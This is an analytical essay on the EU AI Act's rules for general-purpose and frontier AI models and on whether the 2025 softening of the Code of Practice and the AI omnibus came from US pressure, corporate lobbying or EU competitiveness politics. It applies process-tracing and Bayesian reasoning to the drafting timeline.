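# Did American pressure or European politics weaken the EU's rules for frontier AI?

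## What the EU's frontier AI rules require and what was weakened in 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages over several years. In 2025, before many of those duties had begun, the EU softened some of its AI rules and proposed to postpone others. Several groups wanted this at the same time. The US government was attacking European technology regulation, American AI developers were lobbying in Brussels, European companies were asking for a pause, and the EU had started its own programme to cut regulation and make its economy more competitive. It is unclear how much each of them contributed, and how much would have changed anyway, since long negotiations over technical texts tend to end in compromise.

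The rules for the most capable AI models and the rules for other uses of AI are in different parts of the Act. The EU softened them through different procedures and to different degrees, so the reasons for softening one may not explain the other.

### AI systems and general-purpose models

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that sorts job applications. A provider's duties depend on how its system is used. The Act bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The next strictest category is high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives CV-sorting, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The high-risk rules require a provider, before selling such a system, to set up risk management, check the quality of the data, provide for human oversight and put the system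 through a conformity assessment, the EU's usual procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties, and the rest are unregulated. The Commission's answers to common questions repeat an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems fall into this last group.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the French company Mistral's chatbot. Such a model becomes an AI system when a developer adds other components, such as a chat window. The chapter's duties fall on the model's provider, normally the company that trained it. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can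 produce language or turn text into images or video.

The Act applies stricter duties to a smaller class of these models, those that carry what it calls systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

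The threshold is a stand-in for capability, chosen partly because a company can estimate the figure before a large training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It generally cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model harmless, because the test is what the model could do without them. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes, using a delegated act, which is a form of secondary legislation.

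### The duties and the fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises such models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model openly and free of charge are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk.

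Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, has the current wording. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the Union;
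- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

That is nearly all there is. Article 55 has no list of tests and no statement of how much risk is too much.

The Commission may fine a provider that breaks these rules, intentionally or through negligence. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same cap applies to a provider that refuses to give the Commission documents or access to a model. The maximum percentage is also 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules, but 7% for use of a banned practice.

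### What the Code adds

Articles 53 and 55 are short, so the Act provided for a code of practice to supply the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary text that shows developers how to comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security covers only those with systemic risk. That chapter and Article 55 together make up the EU's frontier AI rules. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, counts 40 measures in the whole Code.

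The safety chapter sets out steps for meeting the general duty to manage risk, which the American law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) summarises from the final text. A company that signs writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework states when during development the company will run lighter tests, who is responsible for what, and which criteria it will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Before release, the company carries out a full assessment in which it identifies and analyses the risks, compares them with its criteria, adds safeguards and assesses again. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying the release. After release, it has to report serious incidents within set deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Even the finished Code leaves the most consequential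 judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer in the first instance.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that they comply. But signing has practical advantages. The AI Office has said it will regard companies that follow the Code as meeting the corresponding duties, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

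### Who decides

Changing the Act itself requires ordinary EU legislation, except for a few details such as the compute threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the change. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, must then agree on a text.

Independent experts chosen by the Commission chaired the working groups and wrote the Code. They included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office organised the process, and nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round, including companies, civil society groups and rightsholders. The AI Office then assessed the result together with the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. Neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on the wording. Anyone who wanted a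 softer Code therefore had to persuade a handful of chairs and the Commission officials around them, but did not need the Commission proposal and the majorities in the Parliament and the Council that softening the Act required.

### What the EU softened, and when

The changes fall into four groups.

- **November 2024 to July 2025, frontier and other general-purpose models.** The chairs published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 before the final version of 10 July. Paul, Weiss found the final safety chapter much reduced from earlier versions, with principles in place of many specific commitments, although some of the copyright measures had become stricter.
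- **February 2025, AI in general.** The Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The proposal set no safety duties specific to frontier models.
- **May to August 2025, frontier and other general-purpose models.** The Code missed its legal deadline of 2 May by ten weeks, which left developers about three weeks to study it before their duties began. The Commission then promised to treat companies that could not follow all of it at once as acting in good faith, and to spend the first year mainly on technical exchanges with them.
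- **November 2025 to July 2026, mainly other AI.** On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a regulation amending the Act. Its main effect is to postpone the high-risk rules, by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The omnibus became law quickly. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk rules was originally due to apply. A few of its provisions strengthen the rules. It bans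 AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and it gives the AI Office wider powers over systems that run on a provider's own general-purpose model.

### What stayed in place

The duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, began on 2 August 2025, the date set in the 2024 Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had confirmed that date well before the disputes of summer 2025. In July 2025, European chief executives asked for a two-year halt. The Commission replied that the legal deadlines would stand, but it was willing to discuss when companies should start to apply the Code and suggested the end of the year.

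The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them: the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrective measures and impose fines. The one-year delay was in the original 2024 law and was not a concession made in 2025, because Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* left the article on fines out of the provisions that started in August 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this extra time also dates from 2024.

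The omnibus changed some procedures for codes of practice but not the substance of the frontier duties. The threshold is still 10^25 operations, the four duties in Article 55 remain, and fines are still capped at 3%. Because the threshold is fixed, the law covers more models as training runs grow. The case that the EU weakened its rules for frontier models therefore rests almost entirely on the Code and on how gently the Commission applied it in the first year.

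### The baseline problem

The Code's final safety chapter is weaker than the earlier drafts, but it may not be weaker than the Act. The Code's stated purpose is to help providers meet the duties they already have "without creating new ones", so the chairs had reason to cut back anything in the early drafts that went further than the Act, regardless of lobbying.

The final copyright chapter asks less of developers than an earlier draft did, but their duty under Article 53 is the same as it was in 2024. The draft had asked developers to look into the origins of data that they obtained by means other than crawling the web. Rightsholders lost this provision in the final version. Article 53 requires a copyright policy that respects opt-outs, but it has no separate duty to investigate where such data came from.

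The comparison is harder for frontier safety because Article 55 is worded so broadly. A company could "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" by following a long list of prescribed steps or a few pages of principles, and either might satisfy the law. The Commission judged the final Code adequate in August 2025. That judgement carries some weight, but the AI Office had organised the drafting and was hardly independent. Finding that the final Code covers the Act's duties also doesn't establish that the longer drafts exceeded them. Marcelin and Apraxine report that some technology companies thought even the final Code went beyond the Act, while civil society groups acknowledged improvements but were still dissatisfied.

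Removing detail from a code can matter in practice even if the legal duty is unchanged. If a code lists a specific test, the AI Office can check whether the company ran it. But if it requires only an appropriate assessment, the company first decides what is appropriate, and the Office has to show that the choice was a bad one. Paul, Weiss, writing for companies that might sign, found it unclear what a safety framework should contain.

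The other changes are easier to assess. The omnibus amended an existing law, so anyone can compare the old dates with the new ones. The liability directive was only a proposal, so its withdrawal meant that Europeans did not get a protection they had been promised.

A claim about causes also requires a comparison with the text the EU would have adopted if one of the pressures had been absent, which nobody can observe. The March 2025 draft is the closest available substitute for the Code, but it is imperfect because drafters may well include more than they expect to keep after negotiation.

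## Five explanations and the evidence that could separate them

Each of the five explanations needs to specify who acted, through what channel, who made the decision, and what would have happened otherwise. "American pressure played a role" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify who pressured whom, or how. Each explanation also needs to be tested separately for the Code and the AI omnibus, because different people decided on them.

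### Five causal claims

One explanation is US government pressure. On this account, the Trump administration used letters, speeches, trade talks and the fear of retaliation to push the Commission's leadership into making concessions on the Code or proposing softer law. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025), a Financial Times report, describes EU fears that President Trump would start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. If this explanation is right, then without US pressure the Code would have kept more of its early commitments, and the omnibus would have been narrower, later or absent.

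The US developer lobbying explanation is that American AI companies and their associations persuaded the chairs, the AI Office or the commissioners directly, through meetings and written comments or by hinting that they might not sign. It doesn't require a threat from any government. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. If this explanation is right, then without that access the chairs would have read those companies' objections as one set of comments among hundreds and kept more of the text.

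European companies have an extra way to lobby, through their national governments, which vote in the Council. They can also write to the Commission president, as Mistral and Airbus did in July 2025. Some governments were receptive, and RANE, a risk analysis firm, notes that France, Germany and Italy worried during the drafting of the Act that it would hold Europe back in competition with the United States and China. Without lobbying from European firms, governments would have had less reason to support a delay, and the high-risk rules might have started on time.

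One explanation is that the EU institutions weakened the rules as part of their own competitiveness agenda. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the European economy that called for simpler regulation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then built much of it into the programme for her second term. If this explanation is right, officials were looking for rules to cut in many fields, and the AI Act was one candidate. They would have proposed something like the omnibus even if no company or foreign government had asked.

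Drafting compromise could explain the changes without more pressure than any technical text attracts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI entered the negotiations over the Act late, which helps to explain why the Act left so much to the Code. Drafters in that position may start with a long list of measures and drop those that prove unworkable or go beyond the law. If that is what happened, the Code would have shrunk about as much under a US government friendly to the EU's rules.

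Lobbying is hard to distinguish from drafting compromise. Suppose a developer tells the chairs that a test named in the draft does not exist, and they delete it. The deletion is a result of lobbying if they made it because of who was asking, rather than a drafting compromise they would also have made for a university researcher who raised the same point.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the traces that each explanation should have left and, after "not", those that would count against it.

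| Explanation | Timing | Provisions changed | Statements | Lobbying records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government pressure | Softening follows American demands or stages of the trade talks; not the same softening beforehand | Rules that Washington named or that fall mainly on American companies; not relief useful only to Europeans | Officials mention retaliation, at least in private; not earlier plans for the same change | High-level contacts between governments on AI; not only routine company meetings |
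| US developer lobbying | Changes follow company comments and meetings, even before Trump's return; not the calendar of trade talks | Particular duties that American developers opposed, perhaps in their wording; not duties they accepted | Drafters cite developers' objections or the risk that they won't sign; not tariffs | Many meetings with American developers, and papers requesting the changes; not equal access for critics |
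| European company lobbying | Changes follow appeals from European firms or their governments; not decisions taken before those appeals | High-risk rules for industrial products, and help for smaller developers; not relief for the largest models alone | National ministers repeat the firms' arguments; not indifference in the capitals | Meetings with European firms and national ministries; not mainly American visitors |
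| Competitiveness agenda | Plans date from the Draghi report or the new Commission's programme; not a sudden start after a threat | Similar cuts in many laws, including some of no interest to Washington; not AI alone | Internal papers give cost and simplification as reasons; not only the press releases | Planning documents older than the lobbyists' requests; not proposals copied from them |
| Drafting compromise | Steady revision from the first draft on; not a sharp turn after an outside event | Vague, unworkable or legally excessive measures go, and some others get stricter; not changes that all favour one side | Drafters give a technical or legal reason for each change; not instructions from above | Comments from all sides, with some success for each; not private access for one |

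Many observations fit several of the explanations. Timing is particularly weak evidence because the events are so close together. The US Mission to the EU sent a letter on 25 April 2025, European companies sent theirs on 3 July, and the final Code came out on 10 July.

The column on provisions is more promising. Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that different causes can produce the same type of outcome but usually leave different details in it. Any of the five explanations could account for a weaker Code, so it would be much more informative to find that the Code had lost precisely the duties that only American developers opposed. This method depends on further assumptions, though, such as that officials in Washington knew which provisions would cost American companies most.

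### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing means testing rival explanations of an event by looking for the traces each should have left along the way. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, lists what researchers look for when they suspect lobbying: what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whether it reached the decision-makers, how they responded, how far the result matched its aims and whether it was satisfied. One well-known example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, and the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles inferred the group's influence from its access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions and the timing. Supporters of several explanations for 2025 could make a similar case, so the strength of each trace matters.

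Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, which differ in what passing or failing does to an explanation.

A "straw in the wind" is evidence that makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. The US Mission's April letter urged the Commission to discard the draft Code, and the version published in July had a much shorter safety chapter. This sequence fits the explanation that US government pressure weakened the Code, but it fits other explanations nearly as well. Without the letter, the US pressure explanation would be only slightly weaker, because governments can also apply pressure in private.

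A hoop test can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. One such test is whether the proposed cause came before the effect. Fortune (2025) reported that the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, made it optional for companies to consider risks to democracy and non-discrimination, whereas the first two drafts had counted large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The April letter cannot have caused a change made in March. Earlier American pressure could have, since Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris in February. Lobbying by US developers could have too. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a confidential Meta paper from early 2025 that called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

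Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only a little. An email telling the chairs to drop a measure because Washington had threatened tariffs would qualify. The closest public evidence is in the Financial Times report, where an unnamed senior EU official said Brussels was "engaging" with Washington about changes to the Act. But the official named no provision and described the talks as part of the EU's wider simplification process, which is also what one would expect from the competitiveness agenda. And the remark dates from November 2025, four months after the Code.

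A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. For the Code, it would require something like a complete internal record of one measure, with every version dated and every edit explained. If the record showed that the chairs had planned to keep the measure but cut it after a call from Washington, and it ruled out every other reason for the cut, US government pressure would be established for that measure. If it showed that the chairs cut the measure for legal reasons before anyone in Washington took an interest, that explanation would fail. No such record of the Code is public, and BetterEvaluation, a resource site for people who evaluate public programmes, notes that such evidence is rarely available.

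### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Collier treats the four categories as a rough guide. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would do without them, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree and there is no natural point at which a straw becomes a smoking gun. They compare two explanations directly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

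P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

Here H₁ and H₂ are two rival explanations and E is a piece of evidence. P(E | H₁) is the probability of finding that evidence if H₁ is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the evidence supports H₁ over H₂, and if it is below 1, the evidence supports H₂ over H₁. If it is 1, the evidence doesn't help us choose between them, even if it looks dramatic.

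In a numerical example from Bennett (2014), *Process Tracing with Bayes*, a researcher thinks an explanation is 40% likely. A certain document would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so it is four times as likely to turn up if the explanation is true. Finding the document raises the explanation's probability from 40% to 73%. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%, because the document was unlikely to turn up either way. To go from 40% to 95%, the researcher would need evidence about 28 times as likely if the explanation were true as if it were false.

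The shortening of the Code looks like weak evidence by this standard. Suppose, for illustration, that a shorter final text was 90% likely if the explanation is US government pressure and 80% likely if it is drafting compromise, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who compared only these two explanations and started at 40% for American pressure should end at about 43%.

Each explanation also has to be compared with a named rival. Fairfield and Charman imagine finding a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, the deletion of a duty that Google had opposed could be good evidence for US developer lobbying over drafting compromise. But if Mistral had opposed the same duty, the deletion would be almost no evidence for US developer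 lobbying over European company lobbying.

Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival better, as Bennett points out. The omnibus mainly postponed the high-risk rules. US government pressure could explain this, since the April letter had asked for a pause of the whole Act. But the delay is more likely if European industrial firms drove the change, because many of them make products that the postponed rules cover. The delay could therefore make the American explanation less probable.

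Several weak pieces of evidence from independent sources can add up to a strong case, but reports that share a source count only once. The Irish Times article came from the Financial Times, and Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) also relies on the Financial Times, so together they are one piece of reporting.

### Getting what one asked for

Preference attainment measures influence by how close the final text comes to what an actor asked for. In the simplest version, a researcher places each actor's ideal result and the actual result on a scale and presumes that a shorter distance between them means more influence. The method works even when all the lobbying was secret, because any influence should still be visible in the text.

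Comparing what actors wanted with what they got does not prove that they caused the outcome. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) says it measured success and not influence, since an actor may just have been lucky. Bargaining between the EU institutions could have produced the same text without any lobbying. The data covered 1,043 actors and 112 disputed issues in 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business was on the whole less successful than citizen groups, but it did better when there was little conflict between interest groups or when the Parliament had a restricted role.

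Those findings apply unevenly to AI. Parliament had no vote on the wording of the Code, so they would lead us to expect business to do well there, though the study covered only legislation. Parliament did vote on the omnibus, but the study attributes business losses to companies usually defending existing rules against a Commission that wants to regulate more. With the omnibus, the Commission was proposing the relief that companies wanted, so the earlier pattern of business losses is a poor guide.

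The measured result also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success change when researchers consider what would have happened without an agreement. Without the omnibus, the high-risk rules would have started on time. A company that wanted a two-year delay and got 16 months still gained a great deal by that measure.

Measuring influence by the distance between an actor's demand and the outcome can also understate the influence of actors with extreme demands. The US Mission wanted the draft Code discarded and the EU published a Code, so Washington did badly by this measure, but its demand could still have moved the text a long way. Dür discusses a study of the 1992 climate convention that rated the United States as much less influential than the EU and Japan, and suggests that this may be because the method penalises extreme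 positions. To assess causation, we need to know how far an actor moved the result, which again requires knowing what the result would have been without that actor's pressure.

Complaints after the event are no better as a measure of lobbying success. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents companies including Amazon, Google and Meta, said on the day of publication that the final Code was still a disproportionate burden. Its members may really have lost. They may also have prevented something worse, asked for more than they expected to get to keep up the pressure, or won the only request they cared about while losing most of the others.

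Researchers can also ask participants and observers who had influence, a method Dür calls attributed influence. The answers record perceptions, and the people who give them often have a stake. Lobbyists may exaggerate their importance to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to present themselves as independent. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports critics' view that the omnibus showed Europe caving in to Big Tech, which is evidence of what those critics believed. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a claim that is easier to check, that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the Code process, but even proof of better access would not show what that access changed.

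Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence because some steps in the causal chain leave no record. He expects preference attainment to overestimate it because other causes are hard to exclude. Using both on the same provision is safer than relying on either alone, but there is no agreed rule for what to do when they disagree.

### Several causes at once

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. In Semafor's account of the omnibus, large American technology companies, the Trump administration and European technology groups all pressed the EU for months before it considered a pause. If the competitiveness agenda and American threats would each have produced the omnibus without the other, removing either one would not have prevented it. The usual counterfactual test would then wrongly imply that neither was a cause. It is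 more useful to ask whether a second cause made the change larger, made it happen sooner or determined which provisions it affected.

Methodologists disagree about how to test causes that overlap. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science and proposes separate guidelines for different relationships between rivals. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply that researchers can nearly always make explanations exclusive by wording them properly. "American pressure mattered too" predicts nothing in particular. But the competitiveness agenda and US government pressure can be combined into five exclusive accounts of the omnibus:

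- the agenda was the main cause, and American pressure added nothing important;
- American pressure was the main cause, and the agenda added nothing important;
- both were necessary, because the agenda supplied a simplification package and American pressure got AI into it;
- the agenda was necessary, and American pressure made the changes larger or faster;
- each raised the chance of the omnibus independently.

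If American pressure and European politics were both necessary, AI should be missing from the simplification plans until Washington complained. If American pressure only enlarged the changes, AI should be in the plans from the start and become a larger part of them later. Bennett and colleagues advise starting with simple explanations and moving to complicated ones only if the evidence requires it. That makes sense here because an explanation in which everything contributed a little can fit almost any evidence.

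The causes are also hard to separate when one works through another. American companies may ask their government to complain to Brussels, and a threat from Washington may make EU officials listen more carefully to those companies. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in December 2024, before Trump took office, that the first draft of the Code went beyond the Act and would burden American companies disproportionately. If the administration later took up such complaints, company lobbying and government pressure were two steps in one process, and adding them together as separate causes would count the same influence twice. The useful questions are then whether the companies would have succeeded without the government's help and whether the government would have acted without their complaints.

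### Unspoken threats and convenient ones

An anticipatory concession is one officials make to avoid a threat before anyone has voiced it. Dür's example is farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how the farm lobby will react before it proposes a reform. The lobby may then have little to do, and a researcher who counts meetings would wrongly conclude that it had little power. The Financial Times report describes EU officials as wary of any move that might provoke the White House. That wariness could lead the Commission to soften a rule even if no American had demanded it in a meeting or a letter.

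The possibility of anticipatory concession makes a lack of letters in the records weaker evidence against American influence. But if both letters and their absence count as evidence for that influence, the explanation can't be tested. Anticipatory concession therefore needs its own predictions. Internal risk assessments should mention retaliation. The softening should be concentrated in rules that affect American companies, and its timing should track changes in the wider trade and security relationship, even if AI was not on the agenda. If none of this appears in a reasonably complete record, the explanation should be considered less likely.

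Pressure can also serve as a pretext. A commissioner who already wanted to cut the AI Act may find it easier to tell a reluctant Parliament that Europe cannot risk a trade war. Equally, a commissioner who is giving in to Washington has good reason to call it simplification. Officials' earlier positions are therefore better evidence than their public explanations. If the same officials had argued for the same change before Trump's election in November 2024, American pressure was probably not their reason, though it may have helped them win. The Draghi report called for simplification before the election, but a general call to simplify is not evidence of a plan to delay particular AI rules.

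### No effect, or the opposite effect

American pressure may have had no effect on the rules. Loud demands are easy to remember, but the EU might have made the same changes for its own reasons. Evidence that the April letter was harsh, or that officials discussed it, would not rule this out.

American pressure may also have made the EU more resistant. According to this backfire hypothesis, the EU softened its rules less, or later, than it otherwise would have, because open threats made concessions politically harder for European politicians, who did not want to look as if they were taking orders from Washington. If this is right, concessions should stall after public attacks and resume when attention moves elsewhere. Politicians who had been willing to compromise should start defending the rules as a matter of sovereignty. The EU should also refuse Washington more firmly than it refuses European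 firms that ask for the same thing.

Fortune's report contains some evidence consistent with a backfire. Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera had insisted that the EU could not bargain away human rights or democratic values to placate the United States. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration, and was the first to sign a letter from current and former lawmakers against the March draft. But Benifei had helped to write the Act and would probably have opposed a purely European attempt to weaken the Code too, so the letter is nearly as likely without a backfire as with one. A lawmaker who had favoured a softer Code and changed sides after an American threat would be much better evidence.

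The EU can also resist and concede at the same time. A commissioner may refuse an American demand in public while officials quietly drop a measure that would have caused trouble, and the two effects may partly cancel in the final text. RANE notes that the trade framework announced on 27 July 2025 had no terms on the EU's AI or digital rules. This could mean that the EU held firm, that Washington cared more about other things, or that the EU gave informal assurances.

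## What the order of events shows

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. His administration cannot have caused anything the EU settled before he took office, although officials may have started preparing for his return earlier. The timeline runs from Draghi's report to the AI omnibus, with pressures in one column and the EU's AI decisions in the other.

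| Date | Pressure | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Draghi publishes his report on competitiveness | |
| 17 September 2024 | Von der Leyen tells her future commissioners to cut administrative burdens | |
| October 2024 | France and other governments question the AI Liability Directive | |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the election | |
| November 2024 | | First draft of the Code |
| December 2024 | The US Chamber of Commerce objects to the first draft | Second draft of the Code |
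| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office | |
| 29 January 2025 | The Commission publishes its Competitiveness Compass | |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance attacks EU regulation in Paris | The Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive |
| March 2025 | | Third draft of the Code |
| 25 April 2025 | The US Mission sends its letter | |
| July 2025 | European chief executives ask for a two-year halt | The Commission refuses to move the legal deadlines |
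| 10 July 2025 | | Final Code |
| 27 July 2025 | The EU and the US announce a trade framework | |
| 31 July 2025 | | The Commission confirms the directive's withdrawal |
| 2 August 2025 | | Duties for general-purpose models begin on time |
| 16 September 2025 | Draghi calls for a pause in the high-risk rules | |
| 19 November 2025 | | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |

### The competitiveness agenda

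The EU's campaign to cut regulation is older than Draghi's report. *2025 Commission work programme* (Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces it to March 2023, when the Commission set a target of cutting companies' reporting requirements by 25%. The AI Act was still being negotiated then. In July 2024 von der Leyen made simplification a priority in the political guidelines for her second term. The briefing presents this as a response to Draghi, but his report didn't come out until September. Von der Leyen had asked him for it a year earlier and may have known roughly what it would recommend. Either way, she had committed to simplification months before the American election.

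Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly in digital technology, partly because of its own regulation. He criticised the AI Act by name. He cited, as one example of excessive caution, the extra duties for general-purpose models above a threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already passed. So a prominent European had singled out the frontier AI rules two months before Trump's election. But his remedies were modest. He wanted the EU to remove overlaps between the Act and data protection law, and he did not ask for a delay.

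The early date of Draghi's report is good evidence that the agenda did not begin as a concession to the Trump administration. It does not rule out lobbying by American or European companies as one of the agenda's sources, since Draghi's team consulted companies and business associations as well as academics.

The Commission turned the agenda into a programme in several steps. On 17 September 2024, also before the US election, von der Leyen sent each future commissioner a letter with instructions to reduce administrative burdens. The target was now a cut of 25% in all recurring administrative costs, and 35% for small and medium-sized companies. The Competitiveness Compass, a long-term plan based on Draghi's report, followed on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office. It introduced the idea of "omnibus" packages, each amending several existing laws at once. On 11 February the Commission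 adopted its 2025 work programme and a paper on simplification that put the 25% target at €37.5 billion.

The first two packages, on 26 February, dealt with sustainability reporting and investment programmes. Later ones were to cover farm policy and smaller companies. This breadth is consistent with the competitiveness agenda being a real cause, since the US government had no obvious reason to want less paperwork for European farmers.

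AI had a less certain place in these plans. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), a leaked draft of the programme's annexes, scheduled a review of all EU digital legislation for the end of 2025. But the only digital laws it listed for simplification were cybersecurity laws, and Anglmayer and Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke describe the digital package in the final programme as mainly about cybersecurity too. Neither version included a delay of the high-risk rules. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that by the end of July the Commission was planning a digital omnibus for 10 December that would cut reporting obligations, especially for smaller companies. The proposal came three weeks early and postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year.

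The plans for AI therefore grew between February and November 2025. This is roughly the pattern to expect if American pressure enlarged a European programme without creating it, but European pressure could also have enlarged the programme. In a speech on 16 September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying the same rules. Draghi did not ask for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, and he thought the Code had helped to clarify developers' responsibilities.

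The European Commission's own explanation points to the competitiveness agenda. Its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the German text of the AI omnibus proposal, begins by citing the simplification paper of 11 February. This is only weak evidence about motives, because simplification could have been a pretext.

### The Code

The chairs published the first two drafts of the Code in November and December 2024, before Trump took office. Any softening between them could reflect worries about the next administration, but not anything it had done. American and European companies could already comment on the drafts, and the experts were revising the text anyway.

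The March 2025 draft, the first to appear under the new administration, came out after Vance's speech but before the letters from the US Mission and the European chief executives. Neither letter can therefore have caused the cuts the chairs had made by March. The chief executives' letter also came only a week before the final Code, which left little time to change such a long text. The senders may still have influenced the drafts, since a company that signed a public letter in July may have been making the same points in private since the previous autumn.

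Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also signalled a lighter Code before the March draft, in a Financial Times interview on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. According to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a blog's copy of a TechCrunch article, she said the Code would limit reporting requirements as part of an effort to cut red tape. The Commission had therefore publicly favoured a lighter Code ten weeks before the US Mission wrote to it in April, which makes that letter less important as a possible cause. The timing does less to rule out US government pressure in general, because Vance had already spoken.

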